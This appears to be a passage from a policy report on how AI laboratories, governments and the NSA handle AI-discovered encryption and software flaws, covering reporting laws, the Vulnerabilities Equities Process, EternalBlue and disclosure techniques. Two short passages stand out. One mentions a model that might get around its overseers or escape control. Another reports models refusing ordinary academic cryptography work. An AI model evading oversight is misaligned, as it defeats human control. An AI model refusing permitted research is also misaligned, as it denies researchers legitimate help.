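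The Accord names no penalty either, and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump told reporters the companies would be "policing each other". But under the text, each company is responsible for "its own technology" and has no right to inspect another. Deutscher notes that the companies had already adopted several of the practices. The outside auditor could still matter, because one who learns of a serious finding can at least ask the board why nobody else was told.

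The signatories wrote that it may eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law. On the day they signed, opponents in the Senate blocked a bill that would have made reviews mandatory. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that advancing technology had made an earlier House AI task force's proposals obsolete and that consensus was "elusive", Duball reports.

### Three findings the rules might miss

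Suppose a large American laboratory makes three discoveries in the same month. Its newest model finds a practical attack on a cipher that most banks use. Its engineers work out how to train a frontier model with half the computing power. Tests show that the new model, available only to the laboratory's staff, does most office work as well as a trained employee.

| Finding | What the rules might bring out | What the laboratory can keep to itself |
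|---|---|---|
| Attack on a cipher | That the model is good at cyberattacks | Which cipher it broke, and how |
| Cheaper training method | How the laboratory trains its models, if the EU asks after release | The method, until the EU asks |
| Model that does office work | That a large model exists, and whether it might escape control | That it can do office work, at least until release |

The attack on the cipher doesn't count as an incident under the laws of California, New York or the EU, because it hasn't harmed anyone. Even if a thief stole the attack and used it by hand to empty bank accounts, that might not meet the American definition of a catastrophic risk, which for cyberattacks requires a model to act without meaningful human oversight. Since September 2026, another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, has required manufacturers to report a flaw in their own products within 24 hours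 if attackers are exploiting it. The Act doesn't cover flaws that nobody has used yet.

Unless a contract obliged them, OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have reported their encryption weaknesses to the US government by choice. A less scrupulous laboratory could have withheld the same findings. One of its employees might then have spoken up, but SB 53 protects employees who warn the state attorney general or a federal authority only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A mathematician on the cryptography team might not qualify, and even one who did would have to show reasonable grounds for believing that the danger came from a catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

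No American rule requires laboratories to report their training methods. The EU requires companies with a model on the European market to keep technical documents describing how they trained it, and to give these on request to the AI Office, which must keep them confidential.

The method could also remove future models from the rules, because the thresholds are based on computing power rather than ability. A model that once needed 1.6 × 10^26 operations and now needs 0.8 × 10^26 would fall outside both state laws while being just as capable, though it would still be at eight times the EU's threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can change them.

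The office-work model is large enough that its developer must send California a summary of the risks of using it internally. That summary would cover the chance that the model gets around its overseers, but could leave out its effect on jobs. Mass unemployment isn't a catastrophic risk under either state law, and both laws exclude falls in share prices from their definition of property damage. If the laboratory plans to sell the model in Europe, it will also have to tell the European Commission the model's size, but a labour ministry might not learn what the model can do until it goes on sale.

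### A duty to report discoveries

Reporting duties today depend mostly on what a model has done, how big it is and whether it is on sale. A broader duty would begin when a laboratory discovers a flaw or an ability that could foreseeably do serious harm to outsiders, whether or not it plans to release anything. The laboratory might then have to tell a named government body within a week.

Complaints about the gap are older than SB 53. In June 2024, a group of current and former employees of AI companies wrote in an open letter that the companies had only "weak obligations" to share what they knew about AI's risks. A California Assembly committee quoted the letter in its analysis of SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required a report within 72 hours of an incident that raised the risk of critical harm, even if no harm had occurred. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A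 later Assembly analysis described SB 53 as a narrower, "light-touch" approach. The 2024 proposal for coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities comes closer to covering discoveries, because a dangerous new ability would itself be a reason to report.

The main argument for a duty to report is that a laboratory's own interests may not lead it to do so. In the earlier example of flawed payment software, a warning helped the country but left the laboratory $17 million worse off. If regulators catch 30% of the laboratories that keep quiet, the fine must exceed about $57 million to make reporting worthwhile. California's $1 million fine would change the decision only for a laboratory that was already close to reporting.

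When every laboratory has a duty to report, none falls behind its competitors by being honest, and the laboratories don't need an agreement that might break antitrust law.

By comparing laboratories' reports, the government could estimate how often others would find the same flaws, which no single laboratory can work out alone. Suppose laboratory A reports 20 flaws, laboratory B reports 15, and 6 appear on both lists. B has independently found 30% of A's flaws, so a third party of similar ability might find roughly the same share. That estimate would be too high for an adversary who looked in different places, since A and B probably use similar models on the same famous targets.

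Liability is an alternative to a reporting duty. After the Accord, Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, called for "robust legal liability" and regulation (quoted in Duball). A laboratory that had to pay a large enough share of the losses would have its own reason to give a warning. But the victims would have to prove that the laboratory knew about the flaw, which is hard if it told nobody.

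A duty to report "foreseeable serious harm" faces serious practical objections. The phrase is vague, so a nervous company would report everything, and an important report could sit unread among hundreds of trivial ones. If five laboratories each sent 200 findings a month and checking one took a day, the government would need about 50 full-time experts. Some findings would take much longer to check. The AES attack took nearly a month to verify.

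Collecting the reports in one place also creates a target for spies. If each of 100 reports had an independent 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be 63%. The agency holding the reports might prefer to exploit a reported flaw rather than have it repaired.

If companies must report a discovery only after they make it, they have a reason not to look. Lawmakers can require tests for known dangers, but they can't list in advance every cipher a model might break. An American reporting duty also wouldn't apply to Z.ai or other foreign developers. China has had a narrower rule since September 2021, which requires technology companies to report flaws in their products to a ministry within 48 hours.

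Given these objections, the case for compulsion is strongest for the cipher, because banks can start protecting themselves as soon as they know, and "a flaw in a system that the public relies on" is a much clearer trigger than "serious harm". For the office-work model, a duty to publish regular test scores would probably do more good. The case is weakest for the training method, because nobody outside the laboratory needs immediate protection from it, and a leak from the government could cost the laboratory billions and let its rivals catch up.

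A reporting duty limited to flaws in widely used systems would have changed little of what OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government in 2026, since they reported their findings anyway. It might have made them report sooner, and it would matter more for a laboratory that was about to sell shares and preferred to delay its report.

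## What a government may do with a finding

A report to the government protects the public only if somebody repairs the flaw or warns the people who rely on it. The agency that receives the report may instead want to keep the flaw secret and use it for spying or attacks. For example, it could use a flaw in a popular phone to read a foreign general's messages until the manufacturer fixes it. Officials call the choice between having a flaw repaired and keeping it secret an equities decision, because several agencies have a stake, or "equity", in the outcome.

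### How the US government decides

For years the director of the NSA decided alone which newly found flaws to keep. President Bush ordered a wider process in 2008, and in January 2014 President Obama made disclosure the default, according to Healey's *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*. The U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) is the public charter. It requires agencies to disclose a flaw unless they can show an overriding interest in using it. The process has five steps:

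1. An agency learns of a flaw that is new and not publicly known. It reports the flaw to a secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends disclosing it or keeping it.
2. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day, and they have five business days to object.
3. If one of them objects, the agencies' specialists have seven business days to look for an agreement.
4. If they can't agree, the Equities Review Board decides, by a vote if necessary. An agency that loses can appeal to a higher level of the White House's national security staff.
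5. If the decision is to disclose, an agency tells the vendor, normally within seven business days. If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board reconsiders it every year.

The board has members from ten departments and agencies: Defense (which includes the NSA), the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), Justice (which includes the FBI), Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Commerce, Energy and the White House budget office. Intelligence agencies don't have a majority, but no company, independent expert or foreign government has a seat.

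Board members weigh how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm it could do and whether users would install a fix. Against these they weigh the flaw's value for spying, police work and military operations, and whether another method would do the same job. They also consider how companies and foreign governments would react if they learned that the United States had known. The board can choose an option between disclosure and secrecy, such as issuing protective advice without revealing the flaw, or telling allied governments in secret. The first option resembles the NSA's warning of 2 December 2026, which urged people to replace their encryption without saying what was wrong with it.

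Some flaws never reach the board because the charter exempts those covered by agreements with foreign or private partners and those tied to sensitive operations. The details of the exemptions are classified. If a laboratory reported a finding under a secrecy agreement, the exemption for partners might apply. An earlier version of the policy, from 2010, which the U.S. government released in 2015, told agencies to classify or otherwise restrict company-reported flaws before the review began.

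The public can check very little of this. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports that the government disclosed 39 flaws through the process in the 2023 fiscal year. Ten of those were reconsiderations from earlier years, so officials had presumably kept them at first. According to Zetter's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, the number of flaws that agencies submitted and the number they excluded from review remain classified. Keith Alexander, a former NSA director, put the share of flaws disclosed at about 90%, and *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* estimated that the government keeps fewer than ten a year. These figures could all be right, since 39 disclosures at a 90% rate would leave about four kept. But they don't measure severity, since a flaw in an obscure router counts as much as one in every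 Windows computer.

The process also assumes there is a vendor to tell, and a weakness in elliptic curves has none. A spy agency could keep exploiting such a weakness for years after a public warning, against everyone who is slow to migrate. It therefore loses less by disclosing the weakness than it would by disclosing an ordinary software flaw. That may be one reason to expect more openness about encryption, though it also means that a public warning doesn't prove the agency has stopped using the weakness.

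In June 2026 President Trump ordered a separate scheme solely for repairing software flaws. Treasury, working with the NSA and other agencies, was to set up a clearinghouse where AI companies could report flaws and the owners of critical systems could receive fixes. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research, complained that the order did not explain how the flaws would reach defenders. The White House launched the clearinghouse in July under the name Gold Eagle. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) lists questions the announcement left open, including who may take part, how long participants must keep a flaw secret and whether a software company may warn its own customers.

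### EternalBlue

The best-known flaw that the United States kept secret and then lost control of was in Microsoft Windows. The NSA built a tool called EternalBlue to exploit it and used the tool for more than five years, according to *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a Washington Post story reprinted in the Daily Herald. Former employees called the intelligence it gathered "unreal" and compared using it to "fishing with dynamite". They also knew the tool was dangerous. In the early days, NSA hackers needed a senior supervisor's approval for each target, and some officials discussed whether to tell Microsoft. One former employee said that a target who discovered the tool and turned it against the United States could have put the entire Defense Department at risk.

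In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools. The NSA then warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. In April the group published one of the tools, EternalBlue, in a form that even a novice could use. On 12 May criminals used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked the files on hundreds of thousands of computers and demanded a ransom. It disrupted hospitals in Britain, the Interior Ministry in Russia and tax offices in Brazil, while American systems mostly escaped. In June an attack called NotPetya also used EternalBlue, and the White House later estimated its damage at $10 billion.

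Defenders of the NSA point out that Microsoft's repair was available two months before WannaCry. They argue that the process worked, but nobody made clear how urgently people needed to install the repair. This is partly fair, but users would have had years instead of weeks to install it if the NSA had disclosed the flaw at the start. Schneier argues in *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks* that any process that leaves such a dangerous flaw unrepaired for years is failing.

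Richard Ledgett, a former deputy director of the NSA, called disclosing every flaw "unilateral disarmament". He may be right about most flaws. Outsiders can't weigh the intelligence gained from EternalBlue against the harm to the hospitals, because that intelligence is secret. Still, the case shows a problem with yearly reviews. A board might reasonably accept a 5% chance each year that a tool will be stolen, but over five years the chance is 23%. The longer a tool stays useful, the more often the board will accept the risk.

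### An agency that makes and breaks codes

The NSA's two jobs, breaking foreign communications and protecting American ones, used to conflict less. Healey explains that during the early Cold War the Soviet Union used its own communications equipment, so breaking it put no American company at risk. Now a general in Moscow and a hospital in Ohio may use the same phone and cipher, so anything that weakens the general's security also weakens the hospital's.

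The NSA's record includes both protection and sabotage, once in the same product. In the 1970s it advised IBM on DES, which became the US standard cipher. The final design resisted an attack that academics didn't publish until around 1990. But the NSA also favoured a short key of 56 bits, and in 1998 a purpose-built machine found a key in under three days.

Dual_EC_DRBG is a clearer case of sabotage. It was a NIST standard for generating the random numbers from which computers make keys, and it relied on two fixed points on an elliptic curve. Someone could choose the points so that they knew a secret number linking them. With that number and a little of the output, they could predict the rest, including future keys. Two Microsoft researchers showed in 2007 that the standard could contain such a trapdoor. Leaked documents revealed in 2013 that the NSA had secretly worked to weaken commercial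 encryption, and NIST withdrew the algorithm. Castro (2026) writes in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that the affair damaged confidence in the government's role in setting standards. In 2015 the equipment maker Juniper discovered that intruders had replaced one of the points in its firewalls with their own, which let them use the trapdoor themselves.

However, people can suspect a government of more than the evidence supports. Many have long wondered whether the NSA planted a weakness in the elliptic curves that NIST adopted in 2000, because the agency never properly explained how it chose them. In October 2026 Anthropic traced the curves' starting values to an ordinary random-number generator set by the clock. Its researchers said this made a planted weakness less plausible, though some questions about the curves' origin remain. Hinchcliffe (2026), a critic of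 the NSA's recent plans, writes in *The New Crypto Wars* that fellow sceptics have to take this evidence into account, but adds that it also looks like "revisionist history".

NSA officials have justified keeping a flaw secret by saying that "nobody but us" could exploit it, perhaps because an attack needs rare skill or an enormous computer. A finding from an AI laboratory fails that test because a private company already has it. Open-weight models are also only months behind, so the NSA would be unwise to assume that everyone else will take years to catch up.

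A laboratory could report to a purely defensive agency instead. Germany and France each have a national cybersecurity agency separate from their foreign intelligence services. In the United States, the nearest equivalents are NIST and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, but Axios describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the technical skill and staff to handle an unexpected encryption crisis. An agency without codebreakers has less reason to hide a flaw but may be less able to judge it.

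The disclosure rule in the national-security argument can allow for mixed interests. Suppose the laboratory tells only the government, and let p be the chance that the government uses the report for defence. If it does, defenders finish the repair in D years. If it doesn't, they finish in S years, as if the laboratory had stayed silent. Telling is safer when

(1 − q) × [p × exp(−rD) + (1 − p) × exp(−rS)] > exp(−rS),

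which rearranges to

**q < 1 − 1 / (1 + p × (exp(r(S − D)) − 1)).**

If a repair takes half a year after a warning and three years without one, the highest acceptable chance of a leak is as follows.

| Assumed speed of rediscovery | Government certain to defend | Even chance | One chance in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of six months | 97% | 94% | 76% |
| Mean of 6.9 years | 30% | 18% | 4% |
| 5.7% a year | 13% | 7% | 1.5% |

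Even an untrustworthy government is worth telling about a flaw that others will soon find. If others probably won't find it, a laboratory that doubts the government's intentions needs to be very sure of the government's security before telling it. The rule leaves out the people a government might use the flaw to spy on in the meantime. Counting them would lower every figure.

### Three earlier attempts at secrecy

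Soon after chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom, the physicist Leo Szilard realised that a chain reaction might be used to make a bomb and asked colleagues not to publish. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris did not. In April 1939 the team reported that each split atom released about 3.5 neutrons, more than enough to split others. Two days later, two German scientists wrote to their War Office about the possibility of a powerful new explosive.

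In 1940 American physicists organised a voluntary system in which journals held back sensitive papers, and this worked better. One withheld result was Fermi's measurement showing that pure graphite would suit a reactor. German physicists got a misleading result from impure graphite and chose heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much the error mattered, since cost also counted against graphite. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on fission, guessed why and wrote to Stalin.

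Researchers were able to keep their work secret once nearly everyone who could do it joined in, but secrecy did not give them control over how the work was used. Szilard helped warn President Roosevelt in 1939 because he feared a German bomb. In July 1945, after Germany's defeat, he and 69 other scientists petitioned President Truman over the use of the bomb against Japan, and the United States dropped two the following month.

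**Academic cryptography, 1977–1982**
In 1977, as university researchers began to publish on public-key encryption, an NSA employee wrote to their professional society to warn that publication might break arms export law. He did not mention his employer. Stanford's Martin Hellman took legal advice and went ahead. In 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders on two patent applications for encryption devices, one of them from George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin. It lifted both orders after a public outcry.

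The NSA then tried persuasion. A group of more than 20 people from government, industry and universities agreed, with one dissenter, that authors could voluntarily send papers to the agency before publication. *Regulating Contested Reality*, in Technology's Stories, reports that the NSA had received 25 papers by 1982 "without mishap", although its director had originally wanted compulsory review. This is encouraging for voluntary arrangements, but it is weak evidence about dangerous findings, because the 25 papers may not have included anything the NSA badly wanted to stop.

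Britain's experience partly shows what the public would have lost if the agency had won. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British codebreaking agency GCHQ, devised essentially the same method as RSA in 1973, four years before RSA's American inventors published theirs. GCHQ kept his work secret until 1997, and online shopping developed using the version the academics had published.

According to the think tank CIRSD, the NSA tried first to stop publication, then to control standards, and finally to limit exports. In the 1990s, American companies could generally sell strong encryption at home but only a weakened form abroad, often with 40-bit keys. There are about 1.1 trillion such keys, and a computer testing a billion a second can try them all in about 18 minutes. With 128-bit keys, the same search would take about 10^22 years.

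The Clinton administration also proposed a chip called Clipper, which would have encrypted calls strongly while the government held a copy of every key. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a flaw in the safeguard, and the plan failed. By about 2000 the administration had relaxed the export rules and abandoned domestic controls, according to Technology's Stories (2019). A survey reported in The Intercept's *New Survey Suggests U.S. Encryption Ban Would Just Send Market Overseas* (2016) found 546 foreign encryption products, although nobody knew how many were secure.

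The export controls did lasting damage at home. Many websites kept supporting the weak export versions of encryption long after they had any reason to. In 2015 researchers showed that an attack known as FREAK could trick some modern browsers and websites into using them.

This precedent is less relevant to AI than it might seem. The 1990s rules restricted software that anyone could copy onto a disk, and they stopped people from protecting themselves. The rules under discussion in 2026 would restrict the search for attacks, which for now works best with models that a few companies control. The fission case is closer in that respect, and the silence in that case lasted a few years.

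### The rules the NSA was weighing in December 2026

On 6 December Reuters reported that the NSA was considering three restrictions, citing two people familiar with the matter:

- People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- The NSA would get a first look at significant findings from AI-backed code-breaking, before anyone else outside the laboratory.
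- Companies would limit their paying customers' ability to use AI to find weaknesses in encryption.

The NSA had shared the proposals with the companies. Reuters could not determine whether the NSA intended them as formal requirements, how the government would impose them, which agency would police them or how widely they would apply. It also could not determine how the NSA would enforce the clearances, which the government often requires for its own contracts but has rarely used to restrict theoretical science, according to the Geo News reprint. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) went further than Reuters, saying the NSA had already "directed" the companies to limit their work, but it also found the agency's legal authority unclear.

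Under the executive order on classification, the government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, which doesn't obviously cover a company's own mathematics. President Trump's June order on AI and security also disclaimed any compulsory licensing. But the NSA may not need a formal rule. The Axios story that interstice (2026) reposted as *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* describes private talks dating back to the summer and reports that the NSA had privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models. Companies that want government contracts and goodwill have reasons to comply with a request, and a court can't easily review an unwritten rule.

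Sam Altman of OpenAI thinks the government should decide. He called encryption a special case because of its importance to national security, and expected officials to set "the rules of engagement" for where the work happens, how researchers verify new algorithms and who hears about them. He said this would require "a new level of closeness" between government and companies. An official decision would also spare OpenAI from making a choice that people could blame it for either way.

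Mowshowitz also supports leaving the decision to the government, because somebody has to make it and he thinks the government is by far the best equipped to do so. He rejects the slogan that nobody can regulate mathematics, and thinks a government largely can stop this kind of work in practice. He is much less sure that the government should choose a pause. If China found the attacks first, he expects it would quietly use them for spying, perhaps even to steal the American laboratories' models, and the public might see no sign of it.

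Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. His view is largely compatible with that of Mowshowitz, who claims only that a government can keep three American companies from doing something for a year. A government could do that and still be unable to keep the results from the world for a decade. The dispute is over whether defenders would use that year well if nobody could tell them what was wrong.

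Castro, who writes for a technology policy institute in Washington, objects that restrictions on finding flaws would leave American companies and the government itself more exposed. In *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (2026), Paul Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, makes the case for academics. He considers the safety worries legitimate but fears that the NSA could achieve the "strangulation" of independent research that it failed to achieve in earlier disputes. Colleagues had told him that models were refusing ordinary academic work they would have helped with a few weeks earlier, and on 8 December, as he was writing, Anthropic announced sweeping new limits on using its models for cryptography. If the best tool belongs to three companies, its refusal may be harder to get round than a letter from the government was in the 1970s, when a professor who ignored the NSA could still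 do the mathematics on paper.

The three proposals should be judged separately. Clearances would make theft by an insider less likely, but AI companies would lose a lot of talent. American AI companies employ foreign experts around the world, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. One of Reuters' sources said that classification might prevent some foreign cryptographers from reading their own work. Limits on customers would stop some criminals, but also academics who might have found the flaw first and reported it.

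Letting a government see a finding first adds little risk if the delay is short. If the median time to rediscovery is six months, an adversary has about an 11% chance of finding the flaw during a one-month delay and a 75% chance during a one-year delay. With the slower RAND average of 6.9 years, the chances are about 1% and 13%. None of the reported proposals mentions a deadline. Without one, a government that sees a finding first could keep it from everyone else indefinitely.

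### Which government?

When WannaCry struck British hospitals, the patients had no say in the American decision that had left the flaw open. The equities process does not require the board to give their safety the same weight as that of Americans. The board considers foreign countries mainly in terms of how a decision would affect US relations with them.

Suppose the United States gets intelligence worth $200 million a year by exploiting a flaw. Each year there is a 10% chance that somebody else will exploit it and do $5 billion of damage, 30% of it in the United States. The expected loss is $500 million a year worldwide but only $150 million in the United States, so a board would keep the flaw secret if it counted only American interests and disclose it if it counted everyone's.

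A laboratory that reports only to Washington accepts the first calculation on behalf of all its foreign users. The US government may even be spying on those users. In 2013 German media reported that the NSA had monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone, even though Germany was an ally. Under a first-look rule, the NSA would also have heard about the HAWK finding before the scheme's international designers did, and might have asked Anthropic to wait.

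People who favour telling only the US government have two good replies. The first is that American companies make much of the software the rest of the world uses. When Google, Microsoft or Cloudflare replaces its encryption, customers abroad benefit even if their governments are told nothing. The second is that every extra government is another possible leak, and most have their own spies. If each of ten governments had an independent 5% chance of leaking a finding, the chance of at least one leak would be 40%. That exceeds the disclosure rule's 30% limit for the RAND average but is far below its 97% limit for fast rediscovery.

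The first reply applies better to a browser than to a national identity card, a central bank's payment system or software that a local company wrote. Someone in each country has to find those systems and pay to replace them, and without a warning they will start late. The United States could compromise by warning only its close allies Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, with which it already shares intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance. That would leave out countries such as India and Brazil. The four allies also want access to encrypted messages, as Castro points out, so telling them would repeat the problem of mixed interests with each one.

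US export law can make selective sharing harder than publication. Information that anyone can freely obtain is generally outside the controls, but sending unpublished technical details to a foreigner may require a licence, even if the foreigner works for the same company in California. The rules contain exceptions for reporting software flaws. A laboratory would need legal advice on whether they cover a new mathematical attack on a cipher, and lawyers advise caution when the penalties include prison. A government that wants its allies warned could settle some of this in advance by issuing the licence.

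China is the hardest case. American officials reportedly fear that it will steal the laboratories' work, so few of them would agree to share any of it. China's rule on reporting security flaws gives its government early access to the reports, and researchers at the Atlantic Council found in 2023 that the ministry in charge shared them with bodies linked to Chinese intelligence. Anything a laboratory told Beijing might therefore reach Chinese codebreakers before it reached the Chinese banks that needed it.

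Supporters of warning China anyway argue that its banks and exporters trade with those of other countries, and that a general warning would reveal little beyond the NSA's public advice of 2 December. Opponents reply that Chinese researchers would learn where to search from even a hint. The longer the NSA's list of methods to replace, the weaker that hint is, so a broad public warning is probably safer than a precise private one.

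Washington also has a selfish interest in how this is settled, because its laboratories won't always be first. If a Chinese model finds a weakness in the new post-quantum standards next year, American hospitals and banks will depend on whether Beijing decides to disclose it or keep it secret, and Beijing can cite Washington's conduct in 2026 as a precedent.

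## Ways to share a finding without spreading the method

Banks can replace a weak cipher without knowing how to attack it. A laboratory can therefore warn them and keep the method to itself, which lowers the risk of a leak but doesn't remove it.

### How a finding gets out

Sharing a finding with outside reviewers before publication risks a leak, because any of them might talk. Anthropic sent drafts of its lattice papers to several outside cryptographers on 16 November 2026 and published them on 30 November. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that rumours built for two weeks before publication, so they started at about the time the drafts went out. Nobody gave away the attack, but the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi posted that he had seen a "very significant" result and that it did not concern RSA, neither of which his readers had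 known.

A thief can also steal the finding from the recipient with the weakest security. A laboratory can reduce this risk by having reviewers read the work on an isolated computer in its offices. Reviewers' use of AI models is another risk. The cryptographers who assessed the lattice attack used AI models to help optimise it and estimate the computing resources it would need. That was reasonable for papers about to become public, but a reviewer who did the same with a dangerous secret could be giving a copy to the company that runs the model.

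The news alone that a result exists can also be valuable. Suppose a spy agency would pay $200 million for an attack on elliptic curves, a search would cost $10 million, and the agency puts the chance of success at 2%. The search is worth only $4 million to the agency, so it doesn't try. If a credible laboratory then reveals that it has found such an attack, the agency might raise its estimate to 50%, making the search worth $100 million.

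In December outsiders narrowed down the withheld weaknesses within two days. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) suspected 256-bit elliptic curves and concluded that RSA and a larger curve might work as a stopgap and that the new lattice standards were fine. According to *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026), Cloudflare's Matthew Prince, who knew more from a private briefing, walked back his warning about RSA and elliptic curves and told people to follow the NSA's guidelines. The original wording is still on Tsai's blog.

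The repairs revealed more. On 3 December Google announced that, from the following March, Chrome would show a full-page warning on websites whose certificates depend on an authority using P-256. *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate* (Martin, 2026) points out that Google didn't explain why it had singled out that curve. Mozilla wrote that nobody had told it what the discoveries were. According to the German blog post *Die Kurve, die keiner nennt* (2026), it still assumed "a substantial advance in classical cryptanalysis", meaning an attack that runs on ordinary computers. Google could have revealed less by retiring several cryptographic methods on the same date, though this would have made more work for website owners.

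Anthropic and OpenAI withheld even the exact dates of their discoveries. An adversary who knew the dates could estimate how capable a model it would need.

A leaked warning is still much less harmful than a leaked method. The disclosure rule in the national-security argument assumes that a leak gives the adversary a finished attack, but a leaked warning only speeds up the search. If it makes the search m times as fast, and the repair takes D years with a warning and S years without, telling defenders is safer even when the warning leaks immediately, provided that

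**m < S/D.**

Suppose defenders need six months to repair a flaw if they are warned and three years if they are not, and the adversary's median time to find it is two years. If the laboratory stays silent, defenders have a 35% chance of finishing the repair before the adversary finds the flaw. If it warns them and the warning leaks at once, cutting the adversary's median time to six months, they have a 50% chance. The warning would lower their chances only if the leak made the adversary's search more than six times as fast.

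The safety of the warning therefore depends heavily on how precisely it identifies the flaw. An adversary dividing its effort equally among 20 encryption methods could search ten times as fast if the warning narrowed the list to two, and silence would have been safer. Narrowing the list to ten would only double the adversary's speed.

### The guessed title

A cryptographic hash is a calculation that turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. Anyone can compute a text's hash in a fraction of a second, and changing one letter produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from a good hash, but someone who guesses the text can check the guess by hashing it and comparing the results.

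On 29 November, Charles Hoskinson posted a hash, or scrambled version, of a title. He could later have used it to show that he had known the title all along, without revealing it in the meantime. According to Aaronson, Michael DeBono recovered the title with the help of two AI models, Gemini and Fable, basically by guessing every plausible one. Mowshowitz gives the time of the solution as 7:10 the next morning.

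The title began "Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms for Integral Lattices" and then specified a second kind of lattice in technical detail. Titles in this field draw on a limited vocabulary, so someone might guess one by combining likely phrases, though not by trying random letters. If a title has eight parts and a model can generate 20 plausible phrases for each, there are 20^8 combinations, or 25.6 billion. A computer that checks a billion hashes a second could try them all in about 26 seconds.

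Hoskinson could have prevented this by adding a long random number, called a salt, to the title before hashing it. With a 128-bit salt, DeBono could not have confirmed even the exact title, because trying up to 2^128 salts is as hopeless as guessing a 128-bit encryption key. To prove his claim later, Hoskinson would have published both the title and the salt for anyone to hash.

The mistake did little damage, because Anthropic published the papers that evening. But specialists could tell from the title that the attack needed a quantum computer, and they could identify the kind of lattice it exploited. A title that revealed as much about the withheld weaknesses would have been far more useful to an attacker.

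### Committing to a finding in advance

A commitment is a hash that someone posts now and explains later. Anthropic uses commitments for flaws that Claude finds in open-source software. Its public ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026. Each is the hash of a document that includes the program's name, the flaw's location and description, and the steps to reproduce it. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) doesn't list a salt among the document's contents, but a guesser would have to reproduce the entire document exactly, which is much harder than guessing a title.

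Anthropic first publishes only the hash and a date. After reporting the flaw to the people who maintain the program, it adds the severity. It names the program and the type of flaw only when the secrecy period ends. Readers can then hash the published document to check that Anthropic hasn't changed it.

Commitments would also help establish scientific credit. If OpenAI had published a hash of its proof about VP and VNP on the day it found the proof, nobody would have had to take its word for the date. The commitment has to be public from the start, though, because outsiders can rely only on the day they first saw the hash. The dates in Anthropic's ledger come from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day a hash first appeared.

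A commitment also doesn't show that the finding is true. A dishonest laboratory could commit to ten contradictory claims and later reveal only the one that turned out to be right. Anthropic makes this harder by keeping every hash in the ledger and marking the ones it withdraws.

### Proving that a flaw is real

A bank or an agency may want evidence before it spends money on a repair. Suppose a laboratory claims it can read messages encrypted with a certain cipher. The agency tosses a coin, encrypts "heads" or "tails" with a key it has just made, and sends the laboratory the encrypted word. The laboratory replies with which word it was. A laboratory that was bluffing would be right half the time, but its chance of guessing 20 tosses in a row is about one in a million.

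The agency already knew all the answers, so it has learned only that the claim is true. This is a zero-knowledge proof, an idea that Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in the 1980s. A dishonest agency could cheat by sending an intercepted message for the laboratory to decrypt. To prevent this, the laboratory can require the agency to prove first, also in zero knowledge, that it wrote the message itself.

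Software flaws need a more elaborate proof. The laboratory has to show that some input makes a program misbehave while keeping that input secret. Cuéllar and colleagues did this in *Cheesecloth* (2023) for known flaws in old versions of real programs, including Heartbleed in OpenSSL.

The coin-toss test works only if the laboratory can run the attack. An attack that cuts the work from 2^128 steps to 2^100 is a serious discovery, but no one could carry it out even once. The laboratory could demonstrate it on shorter keys, but the agency would have to judge whether it also works on longer ones. The test also reveals which cipher is weak, so a laboratory should use it privately to convince a sceptical agency or manufacturer, not to impress the public.

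### Embargoes with an end date

An embargo is an agreement to keep a finding secret until a set date. Without a date, a manufacturer can put off repairs indefinitely.

Anthropic has given maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw before it shares details. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, it aims to share details with defenders after 30 days if the flaw is critical or high-severity and after 45 days otherwise, or as soon as a fix is released. Maintainers who are making progress can get another 14 days. If attackers are already using a flaw, the limit is seven days, which can be extended by seven more. Once a fix exists, Anthropic generally waits 30 days before publishing full technical details, to give users time to install the fix, according to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*.

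Adversaries may find the same flaw independently, which is a good reason for shorter embargoes. If the median time to rediscovery is six months, an adversary has a 29% chance of finding the flaw within 90 days and only an 11% chance within 30. But a shorter embargo helps only if maintainers can release a patch before it ends. Otherwise, defenders learn the details before they have a fix they can install.

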